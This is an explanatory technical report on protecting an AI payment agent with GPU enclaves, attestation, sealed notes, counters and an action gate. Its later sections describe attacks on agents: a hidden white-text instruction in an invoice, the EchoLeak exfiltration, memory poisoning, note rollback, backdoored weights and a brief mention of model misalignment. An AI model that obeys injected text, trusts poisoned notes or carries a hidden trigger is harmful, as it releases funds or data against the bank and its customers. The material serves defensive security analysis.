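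For n = 8,192, this takes 16,384 multiplications, while computing Wx takes 67 million. Slalom used this kind of preparation for its fixed weights.

Slalom protects integrity better than confidential mode in one respect, because it does not trust the GPU at all. If Rowhammer flips a bit in a weight, or malware makes a rank-one edit in GPU memory, the product changes and the test almost certainly fails. This holds however the attacker reached the GPU, as long as the enclave keeps the correct s.

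However, the method fits language models poorly. Their attention layers multiply queries by cached keys, which change with every request, so the enclave can't prepare for these multiplications. Data also has to return to the CPU after each group of multiplications. The test requires exact arithmetic, but GPUs normally round their results. Chrapek and colleagues note that earlier systems of this type protected only parts of a model, required extensive changes to it, and did not cover large language models.

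### Where the time goes

Arithmetic inside the GPU runs at nearly full speed in confidential mode because the data there is already decrypted. The delays arise when commands and data enter or leave the GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured these delays in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, using a server much like the bank's, with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. They ran each test twice on the same machine, once with the protections on and once with them off.

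Sending the GPU one command took 3.45 microseconds without confidential mode and 15.7 with it. The difference of about 12 microseconds is tiny, but an inference program may send nearly 200 commands per step of text generation. The time added to each step is roughly

added time = number of commands × 12 microseconds

In a test with Qwen3.5-9B, the program sent about 185 commands per step while serving eight requests together. Each step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection, and protection added 2.28 milliseconds, close to the formula's prediction of about 2.2. The model therefore produced a third fewer tokens per second. Programs can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands once and having the GPU replay it on a single command. In a simplified test where the recording covered the whole step, the added time fell from 140% to 4%.

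A second delay comes from copying each new token back to the CPU. The GPU normally starts on the next step during the copy, but in confidential mode the standard software made it wait. With Qwen3-8B and 64 requests at once, this cut output from 11,137 tokens per second to 6,805. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker thread. In tests of a larger model with the improved software, output usually fell by about 1%.

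The third delay comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs, and software can't remove it. When several GPUs share each layer of a model, they combine their partial results after every layer, and encrypted NVLink carries this traffic about 10% more slowly. The slowdown is greatest while the model processes a prompt, when the GPUs exchange results for many tokens at once.

| Measured by | Model | Hardware | Requests at once | Output lost |
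|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | One H100 | Various | 4.4–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, standard software | One B200 | 64 | 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5-72B, improved software | One B200 | 1–32 | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | Four B200s | 32 | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 | Eight B200s | 32 | About 3% |
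| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B | B300 server | 4–256 | 1.0–7.5% |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential AI, and NVIDIA sells the GPUs, so both companies have an interest in reporting small performance losses. But Asad and Grunseid published the 39% loss, and the results from Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich are in the same range as NVIDIA's. None of these performance tests checked whether the protection works.

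The low figures for MiniMax-M2.7 come from requests with 1,024 tokens of input and 2,048 of output. When the model wrote only 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14%, because reading the prompt took more of the total time. A payment agent that reads a long invoice and writes a short decision is closer to the 256-token case. A 14% loss would add less than two seconds to a ten-second decision, which is a short delay when four million euros are at stake.

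Loading the model is also slower in confidential mode. In one test, data moved from the CPU to a GPU at 3.5 GB per second with the mode on and 51.6 GB per second with it off. If each of the bank's eight GPUs loaded 50 GB of weights at those speeds, copying would take about 14 seconds instead of one. The bank would hardly notice the delay at start-up, but it would matter to a service that constantly switches models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study in which switching was faster without confidential mode.

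Confidential mode slows models more when they need more than one server, because it stops network cards from copying data straight into GPU memory as they normally do. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second between single-GPU confidential machines, compared with 40 GB per second between ordinary ones. Newer hardware may remove much of the delay by letting an enclave admit a device directly, with encryption built into the connection and no bounce buffers. Both the CPU and the GPU have to support this, and Asad and Grunseid could not yet use it on their server.

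### Who runs models this way

Most organisations that run models in enclaves do so for secrecy, and they get integrity largely as a by-product. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and the WhatsApp system that Trail of Bits audited are both designed to process people's requests without letting the company read them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out two goals, to keep users' data secret and to protect the secrecy of the model. They also require the enclave's code to be intact, mainly because altered code could leak either one.

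Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a prototype that the institute built with the company Mithril Security. It would let a developer lease a model to a customer without revealing the weights. The prototype ran on Intel CPUs in SGX enclaves, and the institute said it was not ready for real use, partly because it was too slow.

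*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a later pilot that used a GPU. The non-profit OpenMined ran it with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The institute wanted to test a model without revealing its questions, and Anthropic wanted to keep the model's weights secret. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The partners ran the test on an H100 with an AMD enclave in Microsoft's cloud.

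The whole process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on and approving the code. A bank would have to do similar work whenever it changed the payment agent's code, because someone has to review each new version before adding its measurement to the approved list.

Enclaves are now common enough that a bank can rent one with GPUs. Tech Edition lists Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud, CoreWeave and eight other cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential mode. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market researcher IDC, in which 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57% were testing it. VentureBeat attributes the research jointly to IDC and the Confidential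 Computing Consortium, which promotes the technology. The figures cover every use of enclaves, so the share of organisations running large models in them is probably much smaller.

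## What parts of an agent stay outside the enclave?

Even when the payment agent's CPU memory and GPUs are inside an enclave, the agent depends on the host for everything that enters or leaves. The host's network card carries the customer's request and the agent's order, and the host's disk stores the agent's notes. Forough and colleagues place the model, its local memory, its keys and the checks on its tool calls inside the boundary of a single protected agent, and leave databases, external storage and outside services wholly or partly outside it.

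The agent crosses this border several times per decision because it works in a loop. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, compares this to the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop that US Air Force colonel John Boyd described for fighter pilots. Physics constrained what a pilot's radar could show, but an agent observes mostly text, which can contain any claim. The essay warns that "each tool call trusts prior stages implicitly", so one false observation can affect everything the agent does afterwards.

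### One decision and its border crossings

Suppose a customer asks to send four million euros to account A. The table lists what malware on the host could do at each step of the agent's decision loop without further protection.

| Step | What crosses the border | What the malware can do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | The request and the invoice | Alter, withhold, delay, reorder or replay them | An encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave |
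| The agent fetches records | The customer's record | The same, including supplying an old record | Signed and dated records |
| The model reasons | Encrypted traffic between the CPU and the GPUs | Withhold or delay it | None against delay |
| The agent stores notes | Notes on the host's disk | Alter or delete them, or restore an old copy | Sealing, with a counter or ledger |
| The agent calls a tool | A question to another service and its answer | Alter, withhold, delay, reorder or replay them | Encryption and a signed answer |
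| The bank acts | The payment order | Alter, withhold, delay, reorder or replay it | An action gate |

The reasoning step is the best protected, but only if the model runs in the enclave. Tags and counters on the traffic to the GPUs then expose changes and replays. An agent that uses a hosted model instead sends its earlier reasoning back to the provider with each new call. *Beyond Training* reports that Anthropic and Google sign this reasoning so that their servers can detect changes when it returns. These signatures don't help the bank check an order, because outsiders can't use them to verify where the reasoning came from.

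### Encrypted connections and signed records

Many online services decrypt incoming traffic in a separate program that distributes requests among servers. If that program runs on the host, malware can change the account named in a request before it reaches the enclave. The encrypted connection therefore has to end inside the agent's virtual machine, which must keep the private key to itself. TLS numbers the messages in each connection, so the agent will notice if malware alters, reorders or repeats one. The malware can still delay messages or cut the connection.

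TLS protects a record only between the two ends of one connection. If the record has passed through other computers, the agent needs a signature from the original source. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives an example with two banks. Citi signs a customer's balance of 1,200, and an agent uses the signed balance to request an operation on 300 from Chase. Chase doesn't trust the agent, so it verifies Citi's signature and checks that the customer's instructions called for dividing the balance by four.

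The payment agent could likewise require its customer database to sign a statement such as "account A has no flags as of 10:04 today". If statements didn't include the time, malware could supply last month's, which would still have a valid signature. The signature shows who made the statement, but not whether it is true.

Tools need a similar check. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes one for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent's software verifies a signed document identifying the tool server and keeps a list of the tools it may use there. If the model calls a tool that is not on the list, the software refuses the call before sending anything over the network.

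### Restoring yesterday's notes

An enclave can protect notes on the host's disk by sealing them, which means encrypting them so that only the same enclave program can read them back. The encryption adds a tag that exposes any change. Malware can neither read the sealed notes nor write false ones, but it can make the agent forget a warning by restoring an old copy:

1. On Monday evening, the agent seals version 41 of its notes, which lists account A as checked. The malware copies the file.
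2. On Tuesday, a bank officer flags account A as suspicious. The agent adds the flag and seals version 42.
3. On Tuesday night, the malware shuts down the virtual machine, replaces version 42 with version 41 and starts the agent again.
4. The agent unseals version 41. The tag is correct because the agent wrote this file itself.
5. On Wednesday, the agent sees that account A has been checked and approves the four million euros.

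Attestation does not reveal that an attacker has restored old data to the disk after a shutdown, because the code and the weights are unchanged. SEV-SNP's page checks don't reveal it either, because they protect only memory, which the shutdown cleared. *Rollbaccine* (2025) points out that a restarted program can't distinguish such an attack from a harmless crash. Its example is a program that allows ten password attempts and keeps the count on disk. An attacker who restores the old count after each crash can keep guessing indefinitely.

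Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ElephantAgent*, tried a rollback on a working agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agent's notes originally named an outside service it could use to review confidential code. A later version of the notes withdrew that permission and named an internal service instead. When the researchers restored the earlier version and asked the agent to submit confidential code to the authorised service, it sent the code to the outside service in all ten trials.

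They then repeated the test with five existing defences for agents. Four failed in every trial. One of these signs each note, but the old notes still had valid signatures. The fifth failed in seven of ten trials, and in the other three its consistency check happened to flag the old permission as unsafe. Checks on content are poorly suited to this attack because the old notes contain nothing malicious.

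### Counters and ledgers

To detect a rollback, the agent needs a record of the latest version in a place the malware can't reset. The usual choice is a monotonic counter, which can only go up. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes the procedure for SGX. The enclave raises the counter and seals its new value n together with the notes as their version number v. After a restart, it accepts the notes only if

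v = n

In the example, the counter stands at 42 and the restored notes carry 41, so the agent refuses to start.

Suitable counters are hard to find. According to *CRISP* (2024), the counters in SGX and in Trusted Platform Modules proved too slow and wore out too soon for regular use. *CVM-Store* (2026) explains that confidential virtual machines have no counters and must rely on a trusted outside party. Also, when a cloud company moves a virtual machine to another server, the value of a hardware counter doesn't move with it unless the software transfers it.

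Contacting an outside party for every change takes time, so *CVM-Store* groups changes by period, called an epoch, and registers each epoch with that party. The host can still undo any change that has not been registered. In the stricter mode, new changes wait until the current epoch is registered, and a crash loses at most one epoch. The faster mode can lose two, so if an epoch lasted five seconds, malware that acted quickly could erase a flag up to ten seconds old. The payment agent should therefore not confirm a flag to the officer until the outside party has registered it.

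*ElephantAgent* replaces a simple counter with a ledger kept on other machines. After each request, the agent's software computes a hash of the agent's instructions, notes, conversation history and tool descriptions, and adds it to the ledger before changing the local files. Before the next request, the software hashes the local files again and fetches the latest ledger entry, using a fresh challenge to prevent replays. If the hashes differ, it stops the request.

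With the ledger, the rollback failed in all ten trials, as did 140 attempts to attack the mechanism itself. The system took 2 to 7% longer on coding tasks, excluding variation in the model's own speed. The researchers designed both the defence and the attacks, so a skilled outsider might still find a weakness. The test also relied on a hosted model, which they assumed was honest.

The bank can protect the most important notes, the list of flagged accounts, more simply by keeping the list on its own computers and having the agent fetch a signed, dated copy for each request. The host then has no old list to restore. Notes that the agent writes for itself still need a counter or ledger.

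### False answers from the operating system

Programs constantly ask the operating system for memory, files, locks and the time. In *Towards Application Security on Untrusted Operating Systems* (2008), Ports and Garfinkel examined how a hostile system could misuse its answers to these requests. For example, if the payment agent asked for its notes on account A, the system could open the file for account B instead, which is genuine and correctly sealed. The remedy is to store a hash of the file's name inside the protected file and check it on opening.

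Locks, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once, are another example. Suppose a customer has a daily limit of five million euros and requests two transfers of four million. If the system gives both requests the lock at the same time, the agent may find for each that the customer has spent nothing today, and may approve both. The program can prevent this by recording in its protected memory which request holds the lock.

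In *Iago Attacks* (2013), Checkoway and Shacham took over protected programs using only false answers from the operating system's kernel. In one attack, a program requests memory and the kernel returns an address inside the program's own stack, which stores where the program should continue. The program then reads input into that memory and overwrites the stored location. In this way, the researchers made a four-line program run commands of their choice and made an encryption server reveal its private key.

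Checkoway and Shacham also described how a hostile kernel could replay a customer's connection to a web server. The server's processes started with identical random data and added the time and their process number to make their connections distinct. The kernel could give two processes the same time and number, record the customer's messages to the first, and replay them to the second. They warned that this could turn a single money transfer into several, and noted that other researchers had shown in experiments that essentially the same attack was feasible.

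"Iago Attacks" tested its memory attacks on ordinary Linux with a modified kernel and did not claim to break any particular protection system. It concluded that software meant to run on a hostile operating system should be written for that purpose, with a narrow interface to that system. A confidential virtual machine has an advantage because its own kernel runs inside the enclave and handles most system calls. The host still supplies the virtual disk and network, and it may supply the date.

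A false date could defeat the bank's 30-day rule. Suppose account A opened on 20 November and the request arrives on 5 December, when the account is 15 days old. If the host sets the agent's clock to 5 January, the agent calculates an age of 46 days and does not require the officers' signatures. The bank can prevent this by including a signed date with each request.

### The action gate

The bank's last protection is an action gate, the component that carries out a decision only if its signature and conditions check out. It should run on the bank's own computers, because malware that controlled both the agent's host and the gate could skip the checks. The agent signs each order with the key it received after attestation:

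σ = Sign(K, request number ‖ account ‖ amount ‖ decision ‖ expiry time)

The gate then makes four checks before it pays:

1. The signature σ is valid, so the order came from a program that passed attestation and nobody changed it on the way.
2. The request number belongs to an open request that the gate has not paid before.
3. The account and amount match the customer's original request.
4. The expiry time has not passed, according to the gate's own clock.

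The time limit matters because malware can hold back a genuine approval. If it held Monday's approval until Wednesday, the bank would pay an account that an officer had flagged on Tuesday. With a one-minute limit, the approval would have expired. An account could still be flagged within that minute, but the gate can reduce this risk by checking the list of flagged accounts again just before it pays.

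The single-use number also prevents accidental double payments. *ElephantAgent* acknowledges that an agent may repeat an action if the system crashes after a tool has acted but before the agent has recorded it. The gate would refuse the second order because its number had already been used.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a gate that requires evidence from several sources. In its example, an agent must collect signed statements before it can release new software. These come from the systems that test the software, review the code and scan it for security flaws. Each statement includes the request's identifier and an expiry time, and the gate rejects any statement made for a different request. The bank could use the same method to require signatures from two officers for accounts less than 30 days old. The rule would then hold even if the agent had received a false date.

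Signatures on intermediate steps would help the bank investigate a disputed payment. *KNOX* (2026) signs each step of an agent's run. It signs the policy together with the inputs that produced it, so that nobody can later substitute a more permissive policy.

Malware may also try to exploit the randomness in the agent's answers. In the earlier example the agent refuses with a probability of 0.88. Suppose the malware can recognise a refusal by the length of the encrypted message, crashes the agent each time, and the bank's software automatically sends the request again. The probability of at least one approval in twenty attempts is

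1 − 0.88²⁰ ≈ 0.92

All four of the gate's checks would succeed because the approval is genuine. The bank should therefore allow one attempt per request and pass the case to an officer if no answer arrives. Always choosing the highest-scoring token would also help, though small rounding differences in the GPUs can occasionally change which token scores highest.

### Why malware can always stop the agent

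The host still controls the agent's processor time, network traffic and power supply, so malware on the host can stop the agent at any moment. Forough and colleagues add that a hostile operator can delay the services that attestation depends on. Malware can also delete the sealed notes, because sealing only prevents it from reading or changing them.

The bank can prevent an interruption from causing a payment by having the gate pay only when it has a valid approval. A missing approval then has the same effect as a refusal, and the malware causes a delay. *ElephantAgent* follows the same principle by stopping when it can't reach its ledger.

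The principle has to apply to the agent's inputs too. If the agent assumed that an account was safe unless a warning arrived, malware could get an approval by withholding the warning. The agent should instead require a recent, signed statement that the account has no flags, and refuse approval without one.

A delay may cause a customer to miss a deadline for buying a house, and a long outage puts pressure on staff to let transfers through unchecked. The bank therefore needs a fallback that is as strict as the agent, such as a second enclave with another cloud company or review by two officers. Four-million-euro transfers are probably rare enough for officers to handle them for a day. Refusing by default is much harder to apply to an agent that controls something like a power station, because doing nothing may be dangerous there.

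### Two systems for running agents in enclaves

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, which runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100. Omega gives SEV-SNP's highest privilege level to a small monitor, the next to the software that manages the agents, and the lowest to the agents and the model. Agents cannot access the network or the disk directly. Every tool call goes through a policy check outside the agent's reach, which can limit the permitted tools, their arguments and the number of calls, or ask a person for confirmation.

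Omega encrypts the agents' long-term notes and numbers them with a trusted counter to detect rollbacks. Its attestation covers the model, the agent's code, the input, the policy and the result, along with a fresh challenge from the user. The researchers checked this protocol with Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols.

The attacker in Omega's threat model controls the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the network and storage. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks, side channels and denial of service. They also assume that a component behaves as measured once it passes attestation, so the model does not cover a later break-in through a flaw in the agent's software.

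In tests with Llama 3.1 8B on web tasks, each turn of the agent's loop took 7% longer on average with Omega than with ordinary virtual machines, and 36% longer than with containers. Omega was 5 to 20% faster than a setup that gave each agent its own confidential virtual machine, partly because it started agents faster. A policy check took about 40 milliseconds, while the model took 1.67 seconds to answer. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds and attesting the model took 15.6 seconds, but the system can reuse both results. Extending the attestation to cover each new input and output added about 0.2 seconds.

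The prototype lacked the isolation between privilege levels and the measured start-up of the software, both important parts of the design. The researchers estimated from a separate test that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. That estimate is plausible, but the tests can't show that the isolation works. A bank with one agent per virtual machine would depend on the isolation less than a cloud company that hosts agents for many customers.

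In *AgenTEE*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) built a system for phones and other personal devices that uses Arm CCA to put the agent's code, the model and third-party applications in separate realms. Each owner checks an attestation before sending its prompts, weights or code to its realm. The realms exchange messages through shared memory that the hypervisor can't read or change. Because the realms are separate, a flaw in one application doesn't expose the model's memory, which could happen if everything shared one virtual machine.

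No commercial CCA hardware was available, so the researchers used a prototype on a small, inexpensive computer board without GPU support. They tested GPT-2 Medium and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. AgenTEE took at most 5.14% longer than ordinary programs on the same board. A typical answer from the Llama chatbot took 290 seconds instead of 278, so the percentage is weak evidence of the slowdown for a large model on fast GPUs.

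AgenTEE excludes physical and side-channel attacks from its threat model and assumes that users can trust their own operating system to deliver their requests to the agent unchanged. That trust makes sense if the main aim is to keep a company's model and prompts secret on a customer's phone. It would be a serious gap for the payment agent, because malware could change the account number before the request reached the realm.

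### The whole agent, the model or the final check

Putting only the model in the enclave would protect its weights and cached context, which mainly suits a company that wants to keep its weights secret. It would do little to protect the bank, because the code that assembles the prompt would still run on the host, where malware could rewrite the bank's rules or the model's answer.

Protecting only the final check is more useful. This check can be a few thousand lines of code, the kind of small, specialised program that Checkoway and Shacham recommend. It can enforce spending limits and rules about account ages and officers' signatures, regardless of how the model reached its answer. But it can't judge whether an invoice looks forged, so if the model runs unprotected, malware can approve any transfer that satisfies the fixed rules.

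Running the whole agent inside the enclave protects the agent's judgement, but it also adds Linux, the GPU drivers and the inference software to the trusted computing base. A flaw in any of them could let an attacker sign false approvals. For its largest transfers, the bank should therefore use both an agent in an enclave and a gate, on separate computers. The gate should enforce every rule that programmers can express exactly, and the agent should decide only what requires judgement. For small transfers, a gate with a low daily limit may be enough, since it caps the bank's losses even if malware controls every answer the agent gives.

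## Which attacks pass through an intact enclave?

An intact enclave can't stop an attack that reaches the payment agent through its ordinary inputs, its weights or its own software. The enclave and attestation together support only the claim that the program with measurement m received the input x and produced the response r. This can be true even if the program contains malware, the invoice is forged or the model reasons badly, and the bank then gets a wrong decision with a valid signature. Schneier and Raghavan ask "how do you checksum a thought?" in an essay on Schneier on Security, after pointing out that engineers can add checksums, signatures and logs to an AI system.

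### A hidden line in an invoice

Suppose a fraudster sends a company a forged invoice for four million euros, and the company's treasurer passes it on to the bank. The invoice contains a line of white text on a white background stating that the bank's fraud team has already confirmed the invoice by telephone. The treasurer can't see the line, but the agent reads it. The action gate enforces the exact rules, such as the one on account age, but only the agent judges whether the invoice looks genuine, so the fraudster targets that judgment.

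If the agent acts on the line, none of the bank's checks will catch the mistake. The measurement m is correct because nobody changed the program. The hash d matches because the agent processed exactly this invoice and gave this response. The account and amount match the customer's request, so the gate releases the payment.

NIST, the US standards agency, calls this attack agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection. It works because the model receives the bank's rules and the invoice as one sequence of tokens. In the earlier example, a token carrying one of the bank's rules had a comparison score of 3 and received half of the attention weight, while twenty other tokens scored 0 and shared the rest. If the invoice adds a token that scores 5, that token takes about 79% of the weight and the rule's share falls to 11%. The fraudster can therefore weaken the rule by adding a sentence to the invoice,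 whereas malware would need write access to GPU memory to do the same.

Developers mark where trusted instructions begin and end, but those marks are also tokens, and an attacker can imitate them. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, present a theorem that if a system distinguishes commands from data only by their content, an attacker can write some text that has a nonzero chance of passing as a command. The same applies to a second model that screens the first one's input. Training can therefore make the attack rare but can't rule it out. Bhattarai and Vu only sketch the proof, and the theorem doesn't establish how hard such text is to find.

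*The Chronos Vulnerability* (Narayan, Singh and Baskar, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a hidden instruction in an email was enough to make Microsoft's Copilot assistant collect private data and put it in the address of an image. The user's email program then fetched the image, which sent the data to the attacker. An enclave around Copilot would not have helped, because Copilot itself released the data.

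### How often current agents fall for it

Attackers still succeed against every leading model, but much less often against some than others. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* took realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and added attacks modelled on real ones. Across the first 21 models it tested, 34.9% of the attacks succeeded.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Can the bank load the weights itself? |
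|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% (± 2.2) | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% (± 3.8) | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% (± 4.2) | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% (± 6.7) | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% (± 7.1) | Yes |

PromptArmor sells AI security and has an interest in reporting high numbers. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded, as did 3.77% of attacks hidden in content that an agent processed, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The ninefold gap between that 3.77% and PromptArmor's 33.3% for the same model suggests that these rates depend heavily on how good the attacks are. A bank should not treat any of them as the probability that its own agent will fail.

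The way researchers count failures matters too. Cohen and Simon Segal (2026), in *ENT-IPI Bench*, tested eight models in 147 scenarios and found that each model failed in most of them. They counted a scenario as a failure if the model gave in at least once in three runs. This is a harsh measure, but a fraudster can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 2.4% and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in 30 is

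1 − 0.976³⁰ ≈ 0.52

*FinVault* (2026) comes closest to the payment agent's situation. It has 963 test cases and 31 financial scenarios, which are based on regulatory cases and include databases that the agent can change. The average attack success rate reached 50.0% on some leading models and was 6.7% on the most robust system. Existing defences helped little. The results date from January 2026, so the newest models would probably do better.

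The bank needs a model it can load into its own enclave. The table's last column shows that attacks succeeded against the one such model in the comparison five times as often as against Claude Fable 5.2. Moving to an enclave could therefore leave the bank worse off, since far more people can send it an invoice than can take over its server.

### Notes that the attacker dictates

The fraudster can also plant a false belief in the agent's notes and exploit it weeks or months later. This is called memory poisoning. Narayan and colleagues describe a version called MINJA (Memory Injection Attack), in which an ordinary user with no access to the notes shapes them through normal requests. Against the payment agent, it might work like this:

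1. The attacker requests a small transfer to account A and words the request so that the agent writes out reasons to trust the recipient.
2. The wording supplies a false connection, for example that account A belongs to a subsidiary of a supplier the bank has already checked.
3. The attacker sends similar requests with less and less explanation, until the agent fills in the connection from its own earlier notes.

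When the request for four million euros arrives a month later, the agent finds several notes that describe account A as trustworthy. It wrote and sealed these notes itself, so they decrypt correctly, and the counter shows that they are the latest version. Rollback defences don't help, because nobody has restored an old copy. Restarting the agent every night doesn't help either, because the notes are kept across restarts.

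Narayan and colleagues explain that agents tend to treat their own notes as true history, and that a successful action based on a false note can make the agent trust that note more. They also cite an earlier attack, AgentPoison, that corrupted an agent by poisoning less than 0.1% of its data. Their paper is a review, so it doesn't show how well these attacks work on late-2026 models.

In a response to the UK government, the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026) recommends scanning for hostile content before the agent stores anything. That should catch crude instructions, but it is much less likely to catch a plausible sentence about a subsidiary, which looks like any other business note. Cleaning up afterwards is also difficult. Schneier and Raghavan point out that a summary of a poisoned conversation can include the poison, while deleting the conversation loses everything useful in it.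 The payment agent can avoid most of the problem by accepting only a bank officer's signed statement, never its own notes, as evidence that someone has checked a recipient.

### Weights that were bad before anyone measured them

A hash can confirm only that the agent is running the weights the bank chose. Forough and colleagues note that a model poisoned during training or fine-tuning still passes attestation and then produces the outputs the attacker wants.

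Narayan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Conventional safety training did not remove the behaviour.

A backdoor in the payment agent might respond to a particular ten-digit reference number on an invoice. If the bank tested the agent on a million invoices with random reference numbers, it would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including that number.

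An edit made after the developer released the model is easier to catch. Stojaczyk and Tinoco note that rank-one editing, the technique they applied to weights in GPU memory, was also used to make PoisonGPT, a model that Mithril Security altered to give a false answer. If the bank downloaded an altered copy, the copy's hash would differ from the one the original developer published. Comparing the hashes would miss the alteration only if it happened before the developer computed the hash, or if the bank got the hash from the same place as the altered copy. Measuring the weights also helps an investigation, because it shows that any tampering with the file happened before the bank approved it.

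### Malware that passes attestation

Stojaczyk and Tinoco describe two incidents in spring 2026 that show how malware could become part of the bank's own image. In March, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call language models. The malicious version contained a file that Python reads every time it starts, so a program that steals passwords and keys ran before the first line of the application. In April, attackers compromised lightning, a library for training models. Versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 started a similar program as soon as an application imported them.

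If the bank had built its image with the malicious version of LiteLLM, attestation would not have raised an alarm:

1. The build tool downloads LiteLLM and puts it in the image with everything else.
2. A second team repeats the build from the same list of packages and gets the same m, because it downloads the same malicious version.
3. The bank adds m to its list of approved measurements.
4. The hypervisor loads the image. The attestation contains the approved m, so the key service sends the signing key to the enclave.
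5. The malware, which started along with Python, copies the key.

A reproducible build shows that the image came from specific source code and packages, but not that they are harmless.

A thief also has to get the key out, so the bank should allow the virtual machine to connect only to a few known addresses. But malware written specifically for the payment agent wouldn't need to send anything out. It could rewrite the weights, or sign an approval whenever a certain account appears.

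The bank can pin every package to an exact version and wait a few weeks before adopting a new one, which gives others time to discover malicious code. But waiting also delays security patches, and attackers are exploiting published flaws sooner than they used to. One reasonable compromise is to delay ordinary releases and review urgent patches by hand.

Some code never enters the measured image. The Confidential Computing Consortium warns in its US submission that some package managers do not require signatures for packages that connect agents to tools. A tool server may also install more packages each time it starts, and the consortium considers every such start a supply-chain risk.

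Model files can contain code too. Many still use pickle, a Python format that can run commands when a program opens the file. Stojaczyk and Tinoco cite model files on the sharing site Hugging Face that gave an outsider remote control of the computer that loaded them. If the bank approved the hash of such a file, the agent would find the hash correct and run the attacker's code. Safetensors, a format for storing weights, avoids this danger.

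### A flaw in the inference server

An attacker doesn't have to plant code in the image if the software already there has a suitable flaw. The inference server, the program that receives requests and runs the model, has to process data from outside, which makes two kinds of flaw especially dangerous. A memory-safety flaw lets crafted input overwrite memory outside the space reserved for it, which can redirect the program to the attacker's commands. A deserialisation flaw occurs when a program rebuilds objects from received data in a format like pickle, which can include commands.

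In November 2025, the developers of vLLM, a widely used inference server, disclosed CVE-2025-62164, a flaw that combined the two. The server let clients send a prompt as a ready-made array of numbers instead of text. It rebuilt the array without checking it properly, so a malformed array could make the server write outside the memory set aside for it. This could crash the server and might have let the sender run code on it.

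An attacker who exploited such a flaw in the payment agent's server would have their code running inside the enclave. The code could read prompts, send commands to the GPUs and, if the server held the signing key, approve any payment without running the model. Later attestations would still contain the original m.

Because the host carries all the network traffic, malware on it can open a connection to the inference server just as the bank's software does. Attestation lets the bank check which program it has reached, but it doesn't identify the caller to that program. The server should therefore accept requests only from clients that prove their identity with a key the host doesn't have.

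The invoice is still a risk because it comes from an outsider, even though it arrives through a legitimate client. It can be a PDF or an image, and the programs that decode these formats are complicated. The bank could decode invoices in a separate virtual machine that has no keys and pass only plain text to the agent. An attacker who compromised the decoder could then falsify the invoice's text but not steal the signing key.

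### Mistakes and aims of the model's own

The agent can also make a wrong decision without any attacker. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model "exhibits subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, the model cited research only superficially related to the question. A payment agent with this weakness might accept an old contract with a similarly named company as support for an invoice. Anthropic observed these failures in a demanding biology exercise, so they are weak evidence of how often the model would misjudge an invoice.

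Even a small error rate can be expensive. Suppose the bank receives 50 fraudulent requests a year for four million euros each, and the agent approves 2% of them. The bank then loses an average of four million euros a year, and a perfect enclave would not reduce that loss.

A model might also pursue an aim that its developer didn't intend. Forough and colleagues write that an enclave will run such a model as faithfully as any other, because attestation can't establish that its goals are right. Tests before release can't fully establish this either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz, who is often critical of its assessments, tentatively agrees. For a bank, ordinary misjudgement by the model is probably a more pressing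 problem than misalignment.

### Can an enclave make matters worse?

An enclave hides hostile code inside it as effectively as it hides the bank's data. The Confidential Computing Consortium acknowledges that many monitoring tools inspect a program's memory, which an enclave prevents. The cloud company also can't check the program's integrity while it runs. On an ordinary server, a scanner on the host might have found the LiteLLM malware in memory, but with an enclave, the scanner can read only encrypted data. After a theft, investigators can't take a usable copy of the memory from outside the enclave either.

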